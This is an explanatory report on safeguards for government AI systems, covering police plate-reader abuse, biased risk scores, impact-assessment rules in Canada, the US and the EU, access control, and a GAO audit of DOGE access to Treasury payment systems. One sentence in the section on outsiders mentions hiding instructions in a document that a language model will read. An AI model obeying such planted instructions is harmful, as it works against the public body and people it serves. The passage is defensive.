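# Safeguards against abuse and unintended harm in publicly governed AI systems

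## What publicly governed AI is and how it goes wrong

A publicly governed AI system is one that a public body builds, buys or runs, and for which it answers to the public. Examples include a fraud model that a ministry writes itself and plate-reading cameras that a small-town police force leases from a company. The US Office of Management and Budget's rules for federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), similarly cover AI "developed, used, or acquired by or on behalf of" those agencies.

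Under the same memorandum, which AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) reproduces in plain text, no system is too simple to count as AI. A statistical model with a handful of variables qualifies, but software that only follows rules written by people does not. This distinction matters little to a claimant, because a badly written rule can wrongly flag thousands of people as readily as a badly trained model can, and most safeguards work on both. The memorandum's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services.

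US agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, about half of them deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 uses that agencies labelled high-impact. The two publications give different growth rates for the year, 105% and 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024. Both depend on what agencies chose to report.

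### The main kinds in use

Some systems estimate how likely a case, such as a tax return or benefit claim, is to be wrong, urgent or fraudulent. In its examples for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission describes a system that checks sickness benefit applications for irregularities and flags some for investigation. A case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission still classes the system as high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension.

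Matching systems compare an image with a database. The FBI reported 50 AI uses in 2025, nine of them high-impact, and FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* lists facial recognition among the nine. License plate readers compare images of vehicle plates with a database. Flock, the best-known American supplier, told The Washington Post for *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) that its cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month in more than 6,000 communities.

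Language models, which produce text in answer to a request, arrived later and spread fast. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that uses of generative AI, which includes language models and systems that make images and sound, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 across 11 US agencies. Most supported internal work such as drafting and summarising. How much harm a language model can do depends on what it is used for. The European Commission treats a chatbot as high-risk if it advises a case handler on how the law applies to one person's claim, but it does not treat a tool that only translates the application as high-risk.

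Military decision-support systems gather intelligence or propose targets and plans, and a commander gives the order. They are the hardest kind of system to study from outside, because the federal memorandum excludes national security systems, which come under separate defence and intelligence policies, and the Defense Department is exempt from the public inventory. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on the press. For example, Brookings cites a Wall Street Journal report that the department used Anthropic's language model Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president.

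### What sets public use apart

People who distrust a government's AI system often can't go elsewhere, as a bank's customers can. Someone who has lost a job usually has only one office to apply to for benefits. *Recital 58* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes people who seek public assistance as typically dependent on it and "in a vulnerable position in relation to the responsible authorities". Drivers can't opt out either, because a roadside camera reads every plate that passes.

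Public bodies can also use force. They take back payments, search homes and make arrests, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 59 High-risk AI systems in law enforcement* cites this imbalance of power as a reason for concern about police AI. It also warns that a poorly trained or poorly tested system may single people out in a discriminatory or incorrect way. A public body that does this fails in a basic duty to treat everyone equally under the same rules.

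A public agency also owes people reasons for its decisions. Brookings points out that an administrator can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce. If the official cannot reconstruct the decision, the person denied the benefit has little basis for contesting it.

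None of these duties passes to a supplier. This matters in practice because contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal uses for which agencies gave details. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that governments cannot shift public responsibility onto vendors and should record what each party is responsible for.

### Four routes to harm

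Abuse is the deliberate use of a system for a purpose its rules forbid. An unintended consequence is harm that nobody sought, such as wrongful flags or unequal error rates. Almost no public system is free of risk. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* covers 200 government uses and judges that every one could cause some kind of trouble if badly designed or badly used. Dividing abuse by who commits it is useful because a safeguard that stops a clerk may not stop the clerk's boss.

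Staff can use a system for private ends. Prosecutors charged a former Indiana deputy who had allegedly searched for one plate more than 2,000 times to stalk his girlfriend (OECD, *Indiana Deputy Charged for Misusing AI License Plate Reader to Stalk Individual*, 2026). The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. Flock, which makes plate readers, has 140,000 active users and says the culprits are a small share of them. That is true of the known cases, but nobody knows how many others have gone undetected.

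Leaders can also order abuse. A police chief in Creve Coeur, Illinois, allegedly told his officers to track his ex-wife, according to *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), a tally by the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm. Internal checks are weak in such cases because the people who would run them report to the abuser. A Georgia woman asked the Post's reporters, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" after her former partner, a police chief, had followed her movements through Flock.

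Outsiders are the third source of trouble. They may steal a password, learn which answers keep a false claim's fraud score low, or hide instructions in a document that a language model will read. They may also recruit an insider. In San Jose, an officer allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser.

An AI system can cause harm without anyone intending it. Researchers found that a score ranking patients by health risk rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because its designers had used past spending on care as a stand-in for need. Kornweitz, who retells the case in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, notes that race was not among the model's variables. A flawed score affects everyone who passes through the system, whereas a prejudiced or careless official harms the people on one caseload. The score also looks the same to every official who uses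 it.

Function creep makes all four worse. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops describes it as the gradual expansion of a technology's functions beyond those its makers first had in mind. In publicly governed AI, this means the gradual use of a system for purposes other than the one a public body approved. Flock's founder put up its first camera to protect one Atlanta neighbourhood from thieves, and police can now use the company's network to search across state lines for a car by its bumper stickers. Nobody has to break a rule for this to happen, because each extension may have its own approval even if no one has assessed the whole system. A stalker with access to a national network can reconstruct someone's week, but could learn little from one street's camera.

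European data protection law addresses this through purpose limitation, which allows an organisation to collect personal data only for stated purposes and bars it from reusing the data in incompatible ways. Kornweitz doubts that this holds, because police and intelligence mandates are broad enough to override it and makers design these systems for reuse. The implication that creep is normal for algorithmic systems is a sound assumption for a system that holds data on a whole population, but it is too sweeping as a general claim, since plenty of software does a single job until it is replaced. The federal memorandum treats a significant change of purpose as a modification that can make earlier evaluations misleading, and it requires agencies to plan for reassessment.

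### Prevent, detect, correct

A safeguard is a technical feature or an institutional rule meant to prevent, detect or correct harm from a system. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, sort safeguards by stage of adoption, level of the organisation and responsible team, which suits a manager dividing up the work. An inspector learns more by asking what each safeguard does about harm and what people must do before it works.

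| Safeguard | What it is | Main task | Does little unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | A documented review, normally before use, of what a system may do to people and what safeguards it needs | Prevent | an official can refuse or delay the launch |
| Access control | Rules and software that decide who may use a system, on which data and for what purpose | Prevent | managers keep the list of users short and current |
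| Audit trail | A lasting record of who did what with a system, when and for what stated reason | Detect | someone reads it |
| Staged deployment | Release in steps, each of which must meet stated conditions before the next begins | Prevent | someone will hold back the next step |
| Threshold | The score above which a system flags a person or reports a match | Prevent | the public body has decided which errors it can accept |
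| Human review | A person's check of an output before it affects anyone | Prevent | the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree |
| Monitoring | Repeated checks after launch, partly for drift: a change in accuracy because people, data or conditions have changed | Detect | a bad result leads to action |
| Register | A published list of the AI systems a government uses, also called an inventory | Detect | agencies fill it in completely |
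| Appeal | A way for a person to have a decision looked at again | Correct | people know that they can use it |
| Shutdown | Withdrawal of a system that does harm | Correct | the work can go on without it |

Some of these safeguards are mostly engineering (a password system, a log, a numerical cut-off) and others mostly institutional (a duty to publish, a right to appeal). The last column of the table shows why the engineering safeguards are not enough on their own. A Milwaukee officer gave "investigation" as his reason each time he looked up a former partner's plate, according to charging documents cited in IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. The log recorded every search, but the case surfaced only when a victim checked her plate on a website that publishes such logs. The Institute for Justice reports that only a few of the dozens of cases it reviewed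 were first discovered by internal investigations. Flock now requires a tool that flags abnormal searches, though a supervisor still has to open the alert and act on it. KQ2, a local broadcaster, reported that the tool flagged an officer in Shively, Kentucky.

Rules also depend on software to enforce them. Police departments promise in their contracts with Flock to search only for "bona fide investigations", but an officer can look up a plate number without a warrant. Such a rule relies on officers' good faith unless the software requires a case number or blocks the search.

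Xavier concludes that no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers, including role-based access, logging, review of the work, and monitoring after launch. The reasoning is persuasive, but Xavier does not test it in the article. Adding layers also helps less if they all depend on the same supervisor, as they do when the abuse comes from above.

### Counting errors: a fictional benefits office

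Arguments about unintended error often depend on arithmetic, which is easier to follow with an example. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 applications a year. Of these, 700 warrant investigation, meaning that a careful investigator with the whole file would want to look further. The office's AI system flags 1,000 applications, 400 of them correctly.

| Fictional benefits office | Warrants investigation | Does not | Total |
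|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

The 600 people whom the system flagged wrongly are false positives. How bad that number looks depends on what one divides it by.

- The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged who are flagged: 600 of 9,300, or about 6.5%.
- The false positive share is wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group: 600 of 10,000, or 6%.
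- The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong: 600 of 1,000, or 60%.

So the head of the office can truthfully say that the system wrongly flags only 6% of applicants, and a critic can truthfully reply that six in ten flags are wrong. The first figure describes an ordinary applicant's risk of being wrongly flagged, while the second helps an investigator judge how far to trust a flag. The office might also advertise 91% accuracy, since the system sorts 9,100 of the 10,000 applications correctly, but this figure is the least useful because a system that never flagged anyone would be 93% accurate. A fairer defence is that 400 of the 1,000 applications the system flags warrant investigation, compared with about 70 of 1,000 drawn at random.

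The 6.5% and 60% figures differ so much because few applications warrant investigation, so even a small error rate among the rest produces more wrong flags than right ones. If only 350 applications warranted investigation, and the system caught the same proportion of them with the same false positive rate, it would flag about 200 applications correctly and 623 wrongly. The false discovery rate would rise to about 76% with no change in the software. A rate measured in one office or year therefore may not hold in another.

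Some of these measures are also easier to obtain than others. Once investigators have closed the 1,000 flagged files, the office knows that 600 flags were wrong and can calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share. The false positive rate also requires the number of applications that did not warrant investigation. The office cannot know this from the flagged files alone, because the system missed 300 cases among the other 9,000. To estimate how many cases were missed, the office has to investigate a random sample of the applications that the system did not flag.

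## Deciding which systems need safeguards and whether to build them

The benefits office could have estimated most of its error figures before launch by running the model on old applications whose outcomes it already knew. An impact assessment requires the office to do this kind of work, record the results in writing and ask someone to decide whether the system should go ahead.

Most assessments follow the same steps. The office describes what the system is for and works out whom it affects, including people who never deal with the office, such as the children of a claimant whose payment stops. It then puts the system in a risk class, which determines the office's duties, such as testing, outside review or a route of appeal. Finally, a named official accepts the risk or refuses it. If the official has no power to refuse, the assessment only provides a record for auditors. Amsterdam refused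 the risk when it dropped Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, after a trial.

Most disputes are about which class a system belongs in, because the other duties depend on it. The team that wants to launch the system usually fills in the form, and a lower class means less work for that team.

### Three designs

Canada classifies systems by a points score. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire, before they launch a system. The questions cover the decision, the people affected, the data, and how easily the department could reverse a mistake. Each answer adds points to a risk score, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, from level I (up to 25%) to level IV (above 75%). Departments earn separate points for precautions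 such as consultation and bias testing. If a department earns at least 80% of those points, its risk score is reduced by 15%, which is enough to move a system that scored 80% from level IV to level III.

That move matters because the duties rise with the level. At levels I and II the software may decide a case without a person, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Level III systems need approval from the department's top civil servant, and level IV systems need it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The scoring makes the level easy to check, since the same answers always give the same level. But departments answer the questions themselves, and a precaution that exists only on paper can earn the same points as one that works. An inspector should start with the precautions claimed for any system that scores just below the threshold for a higher level.

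The US design relies on how the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 defines high-impact AI, and therefore on what counts as a "principal basis" for a decision. The memorandum lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including benefit eligibility, fraud detection, facial recognition and tracking vehicles over time. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, who can overrule that judgement at any time. The minimum practices for high-impact uses are testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a route of appeal and a way for the public to comment.

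An agency can lawfully avoid these practices for a high-impact system in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it, and people can opt in or out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a single system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver must be recertified every year, reported to the budget office within 30 days and summarized publicly. The memorandum creates no legal rights for the public, so a claimant has no legal claim under it if the agency skips the assessment.

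The pilot exemption is new. Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) finds that the memorandum also dropped two protections in its 2024 predecessor, the right to opt out of some AI decisions and the duty to give the public notice in plain language. Langevin considers the new waiver standard more permissive too, but that seems doubtful, since FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) attributes the same "unacceptable impediment" wording to the earlier policy.

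The EU AI Act itself lists high-risk uses. Before first using a system for most of these purposes, public bodies and private firms that provide public services must assess its effect on fundamental rights under Article 27. The assessment covers how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they may suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body sends the results to a national regulator but does not need the regulator's consent. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles individuals. A model that scores claimants for fraud profiles them, so a European benefits office could not avoid the high-risk class by arguing that the software only supports a human decision, which is the argument American managers use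 most.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and policing. Article 113 of the current consolidated text gives the binding date, including any postponement.

| | Canada | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the class | A score on a questionnaire | A definition and a list of presumed cases | A list of uses in the law, with narrow exceptions |
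| Who can refuse | The department's top civil servant at level III, the Treasury Board at level IV | The official who signs for the risk | The public body itself; the regulator only receives the results |
| Easiest way to lighter duties | Generous answers about precautions | A finding that the output is not a principal basis | A claim that the system only prepares a decision |

### The benefits office under the US memorandum

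Suppose the fictional benefits office is federal and has not yet launched its model. It must first decide whether the model is high-impact. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact covers both benefits eligibility and fraud detection. The model's flags determine who faces an investigation, which is why the European Commission classes a similar system as high-risk. If an investigation delays a payment for six weeks, the effect on someone without savings is significant. The office should accept the high-impact label, although the definition leaves room for a manager to argue that the model does not qualify because an investigator decides each claim.

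The agency must then state in the assessment the system's purpose and its expected benefit over what the agency does now. A random draw is too easy a comparison, because caseworkers don't pick files at random. If they find 250 good cases in 1,000 files and the model finds 400, the gain is 150. The office should write this figure down before launch, because afterwards it will be tempting to call any result a success.

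The model's training data come from past investigations, which cover only people whom caseworkers chose to investigate. If caseworkers investigated one district more heavily, the files will contain more problems from that district, whether or not its residents make more false claims. The memorandum requires a summary of the data and their fitness for the purpose, including any information they contain about groups protected by discrimination law.

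Under potential impacts, the office has to consider privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It should cover the 600 wrong flags here, including who those applicants are likely to be and what happens to them while they wait. The office might promise to keep paying people during an investigation. It must also consider the effects of not using the model, which is fair because caseworkers make mistakes too.

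The costs section covers direct costs and expected savings. If each investigation takes five hours, the office will spend 3,000 hours a year on people it should not have flagged, and it should subtract the cost of that time from the savings. The office also sets a date for reassessment and lists events that would prompt an earlier one, such as a change in the benefit rules or a plan to use the scores for something else.

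Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the model then reviews the assessment. The reviewer must record any concerns and gaps but cannot block the launch. The official who accepts the risk must see those comments before signing. The memorandum encourages agencies to choose the official responsible for the programme's results as the signatory, which here probably means the head of fraud control. That official understands the work but also has savings targets to meet.

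The memorandum sets no maximum error rate. The office could record that six in ten flags will be wrong, sign the form, launch the system and still be in compliance. A later auditor would at least know who accepted that figure and what the reviewer said about it.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Federal agencies had a year to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact systems or stop using those systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported its findings in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements.

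These are the best signs that the deadline changed which systems agencies run. They are weaker evidence that the remaining systems are safe, because someone can fill in a field without putting the safeguard in place. NASA's spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The General Services Administration said that it had not needed to end any uses, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk, so outsiders could not check this claim.

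The Energy Department removed two deployed versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, both at one laboratory, from the high-impact class. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system. All three changes may be correct, since a tool that drafts emails or files documents is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the changes also exempted the systems from the minimum practices just as those practices came due. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.

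The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor posted an update. Homeland Security and Justice run many of the systems that can lead to an arrest. Before the deadline, the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*, and FedScoop noted that the bureau had already deployed all nine. The memorandum told agencies to stop using such systems after 3 April, but it names no penalty for those that continue.

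Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses. The department had also retired Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely immigrants awaiting a decision were to abscond. Nobody outside the department knows whether an assessment led it to retire the score. One researcher guessed that the score had not helped.

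### How assessments fail

The most common failure in the American record is putting a system in a lower class than its effects warrant. In January 2026 Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, the department's reason was that the software only supports a decision. One of them, ELITE, helps deportation officers extract information from warrants and criminal records. The department reasoned that ELITE produces only address data, but that data can greatly affect the people who live at those addresses when officers are choosing where to go.

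The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, makes a more careful version of the same argument. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that OPM generally does not consider an output a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM accepts that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool, and holds that the official's own review must justify the decision. This is consistent with the memorandum, under which a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The argument is weaker for applicants whom no official reviews. If software ranks 1,000 applicants and an official carefully studies only the top 50, the ranking alone has eliminated the other 950.

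A dispute at the Small Business Administration shows that officials can reach opposite conclusions from the same definition. The agency was testing a model to flag possibly fraudulent pandemic loans, and its managers told the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, that this use was not high-impact. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reports that the inspector general disagreed and also found that the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory. The inspector general has the better case, because both loans and fraud detection are on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The agency has since agreed to develop a better way of identifying such uses. Even if the agency had labeled the model high-impact, it might have been temporarily exempt as a certified pilot.

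Signs that an agency has moved systems to a lower class can include the same phrase recurring as the reason for unrelated systems, or a record that shrinks when the class changes. Customs and Border Protection moved an identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact class in July, gave no reason and erased the safeguard details it had already published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, the advocacy group behind much of the criticism in FedScoop's coverage, called this possibly the most troubling entry in the update. The move also affects public involvement, which the policy does not require for uses outside the high-impact class, as Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) points out. In the same update, Homeland Security also moved an airport screening tool up into the high-impact class.

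Another failure is to assess a system after launch, when staff already rely on it and it is harder to reject. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from a photograph, in May 2025. FedScoop found that in January 2026 the agency was still working on the impact assessment and had no appeal process for the app. An inspector who can get both dates can easily detect this failure by checking whether the system was first used before its assessment was signed.

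An agency can also avoid safeguard requirements on paper by calling a working system a pilot. ICE did this with a tool that captures and analyses licence plates and had been operating since September 2025. It gave no explanation and removed the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress". A pilot is supposed to be limited in scale and duration and, where possible, open only to people who choose to take part, but drivers on a public road have little choice. An inspector should ask when a pilot will end and how many people it covers.

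Self-assessment without a real review is harder to detect, because the paperwork can be complete. The 2024 policy gave the independent review to the chief AI officer or an advisory board, according to Langevin, but now any agency employee who did not work on the system can do it. A junior analyst may not want to tell a senior manager that a favourite project is unsound. Auditors should be suspicious of a review that lists no concerns about a complicated system, or one whose concerns led to no changes. Some agencies add their own oversight, such as the Transportation Department's committee that advises its chief AI officer on safety, rights and security, though its members also work for the department.

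Waivers have been rare. Of the 20 agency compliance plans that FedScoop reviewed in 2025, most described a process for granting waivers and none reported an approved one. By April 2026 reporters had found one at the Energy Department, which had excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. The small number is not reassuring by itself, because an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards has an easier option. It can find that a system is not high-impact, which takes one written notice, while a waiver has to be renewed every year and reported to the budget office.

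Homeland Security has since given itself a wider power. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. One ban covers improper large-scale surveillance and tracking of individuals. Bowman objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" and noted that a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or expiry date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so when the officer waives one of the memorandum's minimum practices, its conditions should still apply. Those conditions offer less protection where the department's ban goes further than the memorandum.

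### Whether the duties are worth their cost

The case against these duties is that they delay useful systems and deter cautious officials from using harmless ones. OPM makes this case for hiring in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, which puts the average time to hire a federal worker at 87 days and complains that other agencies have been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Small agencies have the further complaint that they must build the same procedures as large ones with fewer specialists. The Small Business Administration paused its use of AI in March 2025 to revise its policies, and GAO (2026) found that the pause was still in force in April 2026 for all but seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

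Neither example shows that impact assessments cause much of the delay. The 87 days measure how long hiring takes, whatever the reason. The Small Business Administration stopped because its general AI policies were not ready, and a working system of risk classes would have let it continue with low-risk tools in the meantime. When agencies listed barriers to using AI in 2025, they mostly named poor data, old computer systems and a lack of skilled staff and money.

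Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, replies that a high-impact label does not ban a tool and only requires sensible precautions for using it. OPM's memo likewise states that the label is "not a prohibition on adoption". Anex-Ries also notes that agencies have had similar duties since March 2024, which gave them a long time to prepare. The objection about small agencies is stronger. The memorandum partly addresses it by calling for effort proportionate to the risk and encouraging agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses.

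Suppose that the fictional office's assessment takes three people two full weeks, or 240 hours. If each investigation takes five hours, the assessment saves that much time within a year if it leads to a change that prevents 48 of the 600 wrong flags. But each month without the model, the office also misses 12 or 13 of the extra cases that the model would have found. An assessment that takes a few weeks is therefore easy to justify for this system, but one that waits a year for a signature is not.

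## Controlling who can use a system and for what

Once an official has signed the impact assessment, the benefits office must decide who gets a login and what each login can do. The assessment may limit staff to using fraud scores to choose claims for investigation. Access control enforces that limit in the software, so a caseworker who is curious about a neighbour's score can't open it.

### How access control works

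The software first has to verify who is using it. People share passwords and thieves steal them, so a careful office also requires a physical security key or a code from a phone. Each person needs a separate account, because if caseworkers share one, the office can't give them different rights or tell later which of them ran a search.

The office then attaches rights to jobs. An administrator defines what an investigator may do, and every new investigator receives the same rights. This role-based access is easier to check than hundreds of individual permissions, but a role can be too broad. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, describes this problem at Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's benefits. In May 2025 the agency's main data warehouse had 1,553 registered users, 334 of them from other organisations. Every user had a role, but a 2024 review by the agency found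 that the warehouse did not separate benefits data by programme or payment. Outside users may therefore have been able to see personal information that had nothing to do with their work.

Under the principle of least privilege, each role gets only the access that its work requires. This covers which records a person can open and what they can do with them. Read-only access lets someone look at data, while read/write access also lets them change or delete it. The same principle applies to software. A fraud model needs to read claims and record a score, but it does not need to be able to stop a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for national cyber security, lists excessive system access as one way that badly designed AI systems create new openings for attackers (ASD, 2026).

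Purpose-based access is narrower still, because an investigator can open a file only while assigned to that case. Suppose the benefits office has ten investigators who split the 1,000 flagged applications. Access based on role alone would let each of them open all 10,000 files, while access by case would limit each to about 100 a year. A thief with one investigator's password would then get about 1% of the files. The protection disappears if investigators can open a case on anyone, or if the software accepts any word as a reason, as it did for the Milwaukee officer who typed "investigation".

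Services Australia's benefits systems also flag staff who open their own or their relatives' records, and the agency checks each week who has viewed the records of celebrities and other prominent people. ANAO counted 116 staff investigations for possible improper access in 2023–24. Monitoring or compliance systems had detected 115 of the cases, and 111 investigations confirmed a breach. Two employees lost their jobs, and most of the other penalties were fines and reprimands. These figures show that automatic checks can catch ordinary snooping, but not how much they miss. Checks for relatives and prominent people wouldn't cover an employee who looked up a neighbour, for example.

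Some actions are too risky to leave to one person. Under two-person approval, one employee proposes an action, such as setting a new threshold or downloading a large amount of data, and another must approve it before the software carries it out. This stops someone acting alone, but two people can still collude, and an approver who gets 200 requests a day will stop reading them. The office should therefore require two-person approval for only a few high-risk actions.

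Bulk export needs its own control because the other controls don't protect a copy once it has left the system. The office can cap downloads, disable USB drives and filter outgoing email for personal data.

The office has to end access when someone leaves. It should do the same when someone changes jobs, which is easier to forget. An investigator who moves to another team and keeps the old access rights may hold a combination of rights that no manager would have approved.

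### An access table for the benefits office

| Role | Can see | Can do | Must not be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Files of assigned applicants, without fraud scores | Enter and correct claim details | Clear a flag |
| Investigator | Files of assigned cases and the reasons for each flag | Record a finding | Open a case on a person of the investigator's own choosing |
| Data scientist | Past claims without names or addresses | Build and test new versions of the model | Put a new version into use alone |
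| Vendor | Test data, and the live system during an approved repair | Fix the software | Copy live records or keep a permanent login |
| Manager | Caseload reports and totals | Assign cases and approve changes that others propose | Grant rights to himself or herself, or edit the logs |

Most of the danger comes from giving one person the permissions of several roles. A caseworker who can also clear flags can invent a claimant, enter a claim and remove the flag if the model raises one. A data scientist who can see names and deploy a new version of the model can adjust it so that a cousin's claim scores just below the threshold. This kind of fraud is hard to notice because investigators look at flagged claims, and these claims would have no flag.

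A manager who can both assign cases and read any file can assign someone to investigate a former partner and then read the results. A vendor with a permanent login and permission to copy records can take all 10,000 files out of the office's control, even though the office remains responsible for them.

The software can refuse to give one person two conflicting roles. This may be impractical in an office of four people, where someone has to cover for a sick colleague. A small office can instead let one person hold both roles for a fixed number of days and ask someone outside the office to review what that person did in those roles.

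The table leaves out the administrator who creates the accounts. That person can usually grant any right listed in it, so the office should require a second person to approve every change the administrator makes to a role.

### The Treasury audit

GAO's audit *Department of Government Efficiency* (April 2026) shows how these controls can fail. GAO examined the system access that the US Treasury gave in early 2025 to staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative. The systems belonged to the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which processes most federal payments, including tax refunds and benefits.

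These were payment systems rather than AI, but the same controls apply to the data that AI uses. A fraud model reads claims and payment histories, so copying those records can reveal most of the information the model uses about a person, and altering them can change that person's score. GAO took its list of controls from a National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue for federal information systems in general.

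The bureau had fully implemented 5 of the 14 controls that GAO selected. Another control, for changes to the systems, did not apply because the DOGE team made no changes. The bureau did worst on the five access controls, of which it had partly implemented four and had not implemented the other.

Two DOGE employees, whom GAO calls A and B, had access. The bureau let B into the payment systems before B had completed security training, because its policy gave new staff 60 days to finish it. B also never signed the security rules. Officials had assumed B had signed them, since staff were supposed to do so before getting a bureau laptop, and B had one. When they discovered the mistake, they asked B to sign, and B resigned the same day.

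The bureau also mistakenly gave B the ability to change data, including payment amounts, in the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to create and certify federal payments. The requester had switched the request between "read-only" and "read/write" several times, and the last entry before approval was "read/write". The administrator was confused about which level to grant, and nobody compared the access granted with the access approved. Officials corrected the error within a day. B did not log in until several days later, and GAO found no sign that B had changed any data.

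The payment information leaked on 30 January 2025, when B emailed two DOGE staff at another agency a file with the names of more than 350 people and the amounts that the US Agency for International Development had paid them. B had no approval to share it. The file had a password, but B put the password in the same email, so GAO treated the file as unencrypted. B had received the file from A, who got it by asking a bureau employee. The bureau did not give B access to data in any payment system until 31 January, so even perfect settings on B's account would not have prevented the leak. A filter on outgoing email could have.

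The bureau had such a filter, but had set it mainly to catch personal data going to recipients outside the federal government. Officials discovered the email only when they examined B's laptop after B left. They judged the disclosure "low risk" because the file contained no Social Security numbers, addresses or birth dates. That was fair for this file, but the same settings could have let a more sensitive one through.

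A's access is harder to assess because A had no account. Bureau staff opened systems at A's request and showed A the data, which officials called "over the shoulder" access. The logs recorded the staff member's actions, so the bureau can't list which systems A saw. An inspector who reviews only the list of accounts would miss this kind of access.

Some controls did work. The bureau's laptops blocked unauthorised software, and when B plugged in a USB device, the laptop did not open it. The bureau also removed B's access on the day B resigned. But neither the bureau nor the Treasury held an exit interview or had B sign a statement of the duty to protect the data after leaving.

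GAO made six recommendations, and the bureau agreed with three. It promised to require training before access, to check that the access granted matches the access approved, and to add controls on sensitive data in outgoing email.

The bureau did not say whether it agreed with the other three recommendations. One was to set a minimum level of background screening for broad access to payment data. The bureau replied that the Treasury's security manual already did so. GAO answered that the manual sets screening levels for jobs but not for access to all the payment data. Another recommendation was to verify that users have signed the security rules. The bureau said the Treasury now had a process for this, but neither the bureau nor the Treasury had given GAO documents showing it.

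The last recommendation was to arrange exit steps for people who leave suddenly, including B. The bureau said that its exit procedures did not cover Treasury employees, but GAO found no such exception in them. This reply is the least convincing, because the bureau had given B the access and so was best placed to know what B still had to protect. GAO lists all six recommendations as open.

### People who can change the rules

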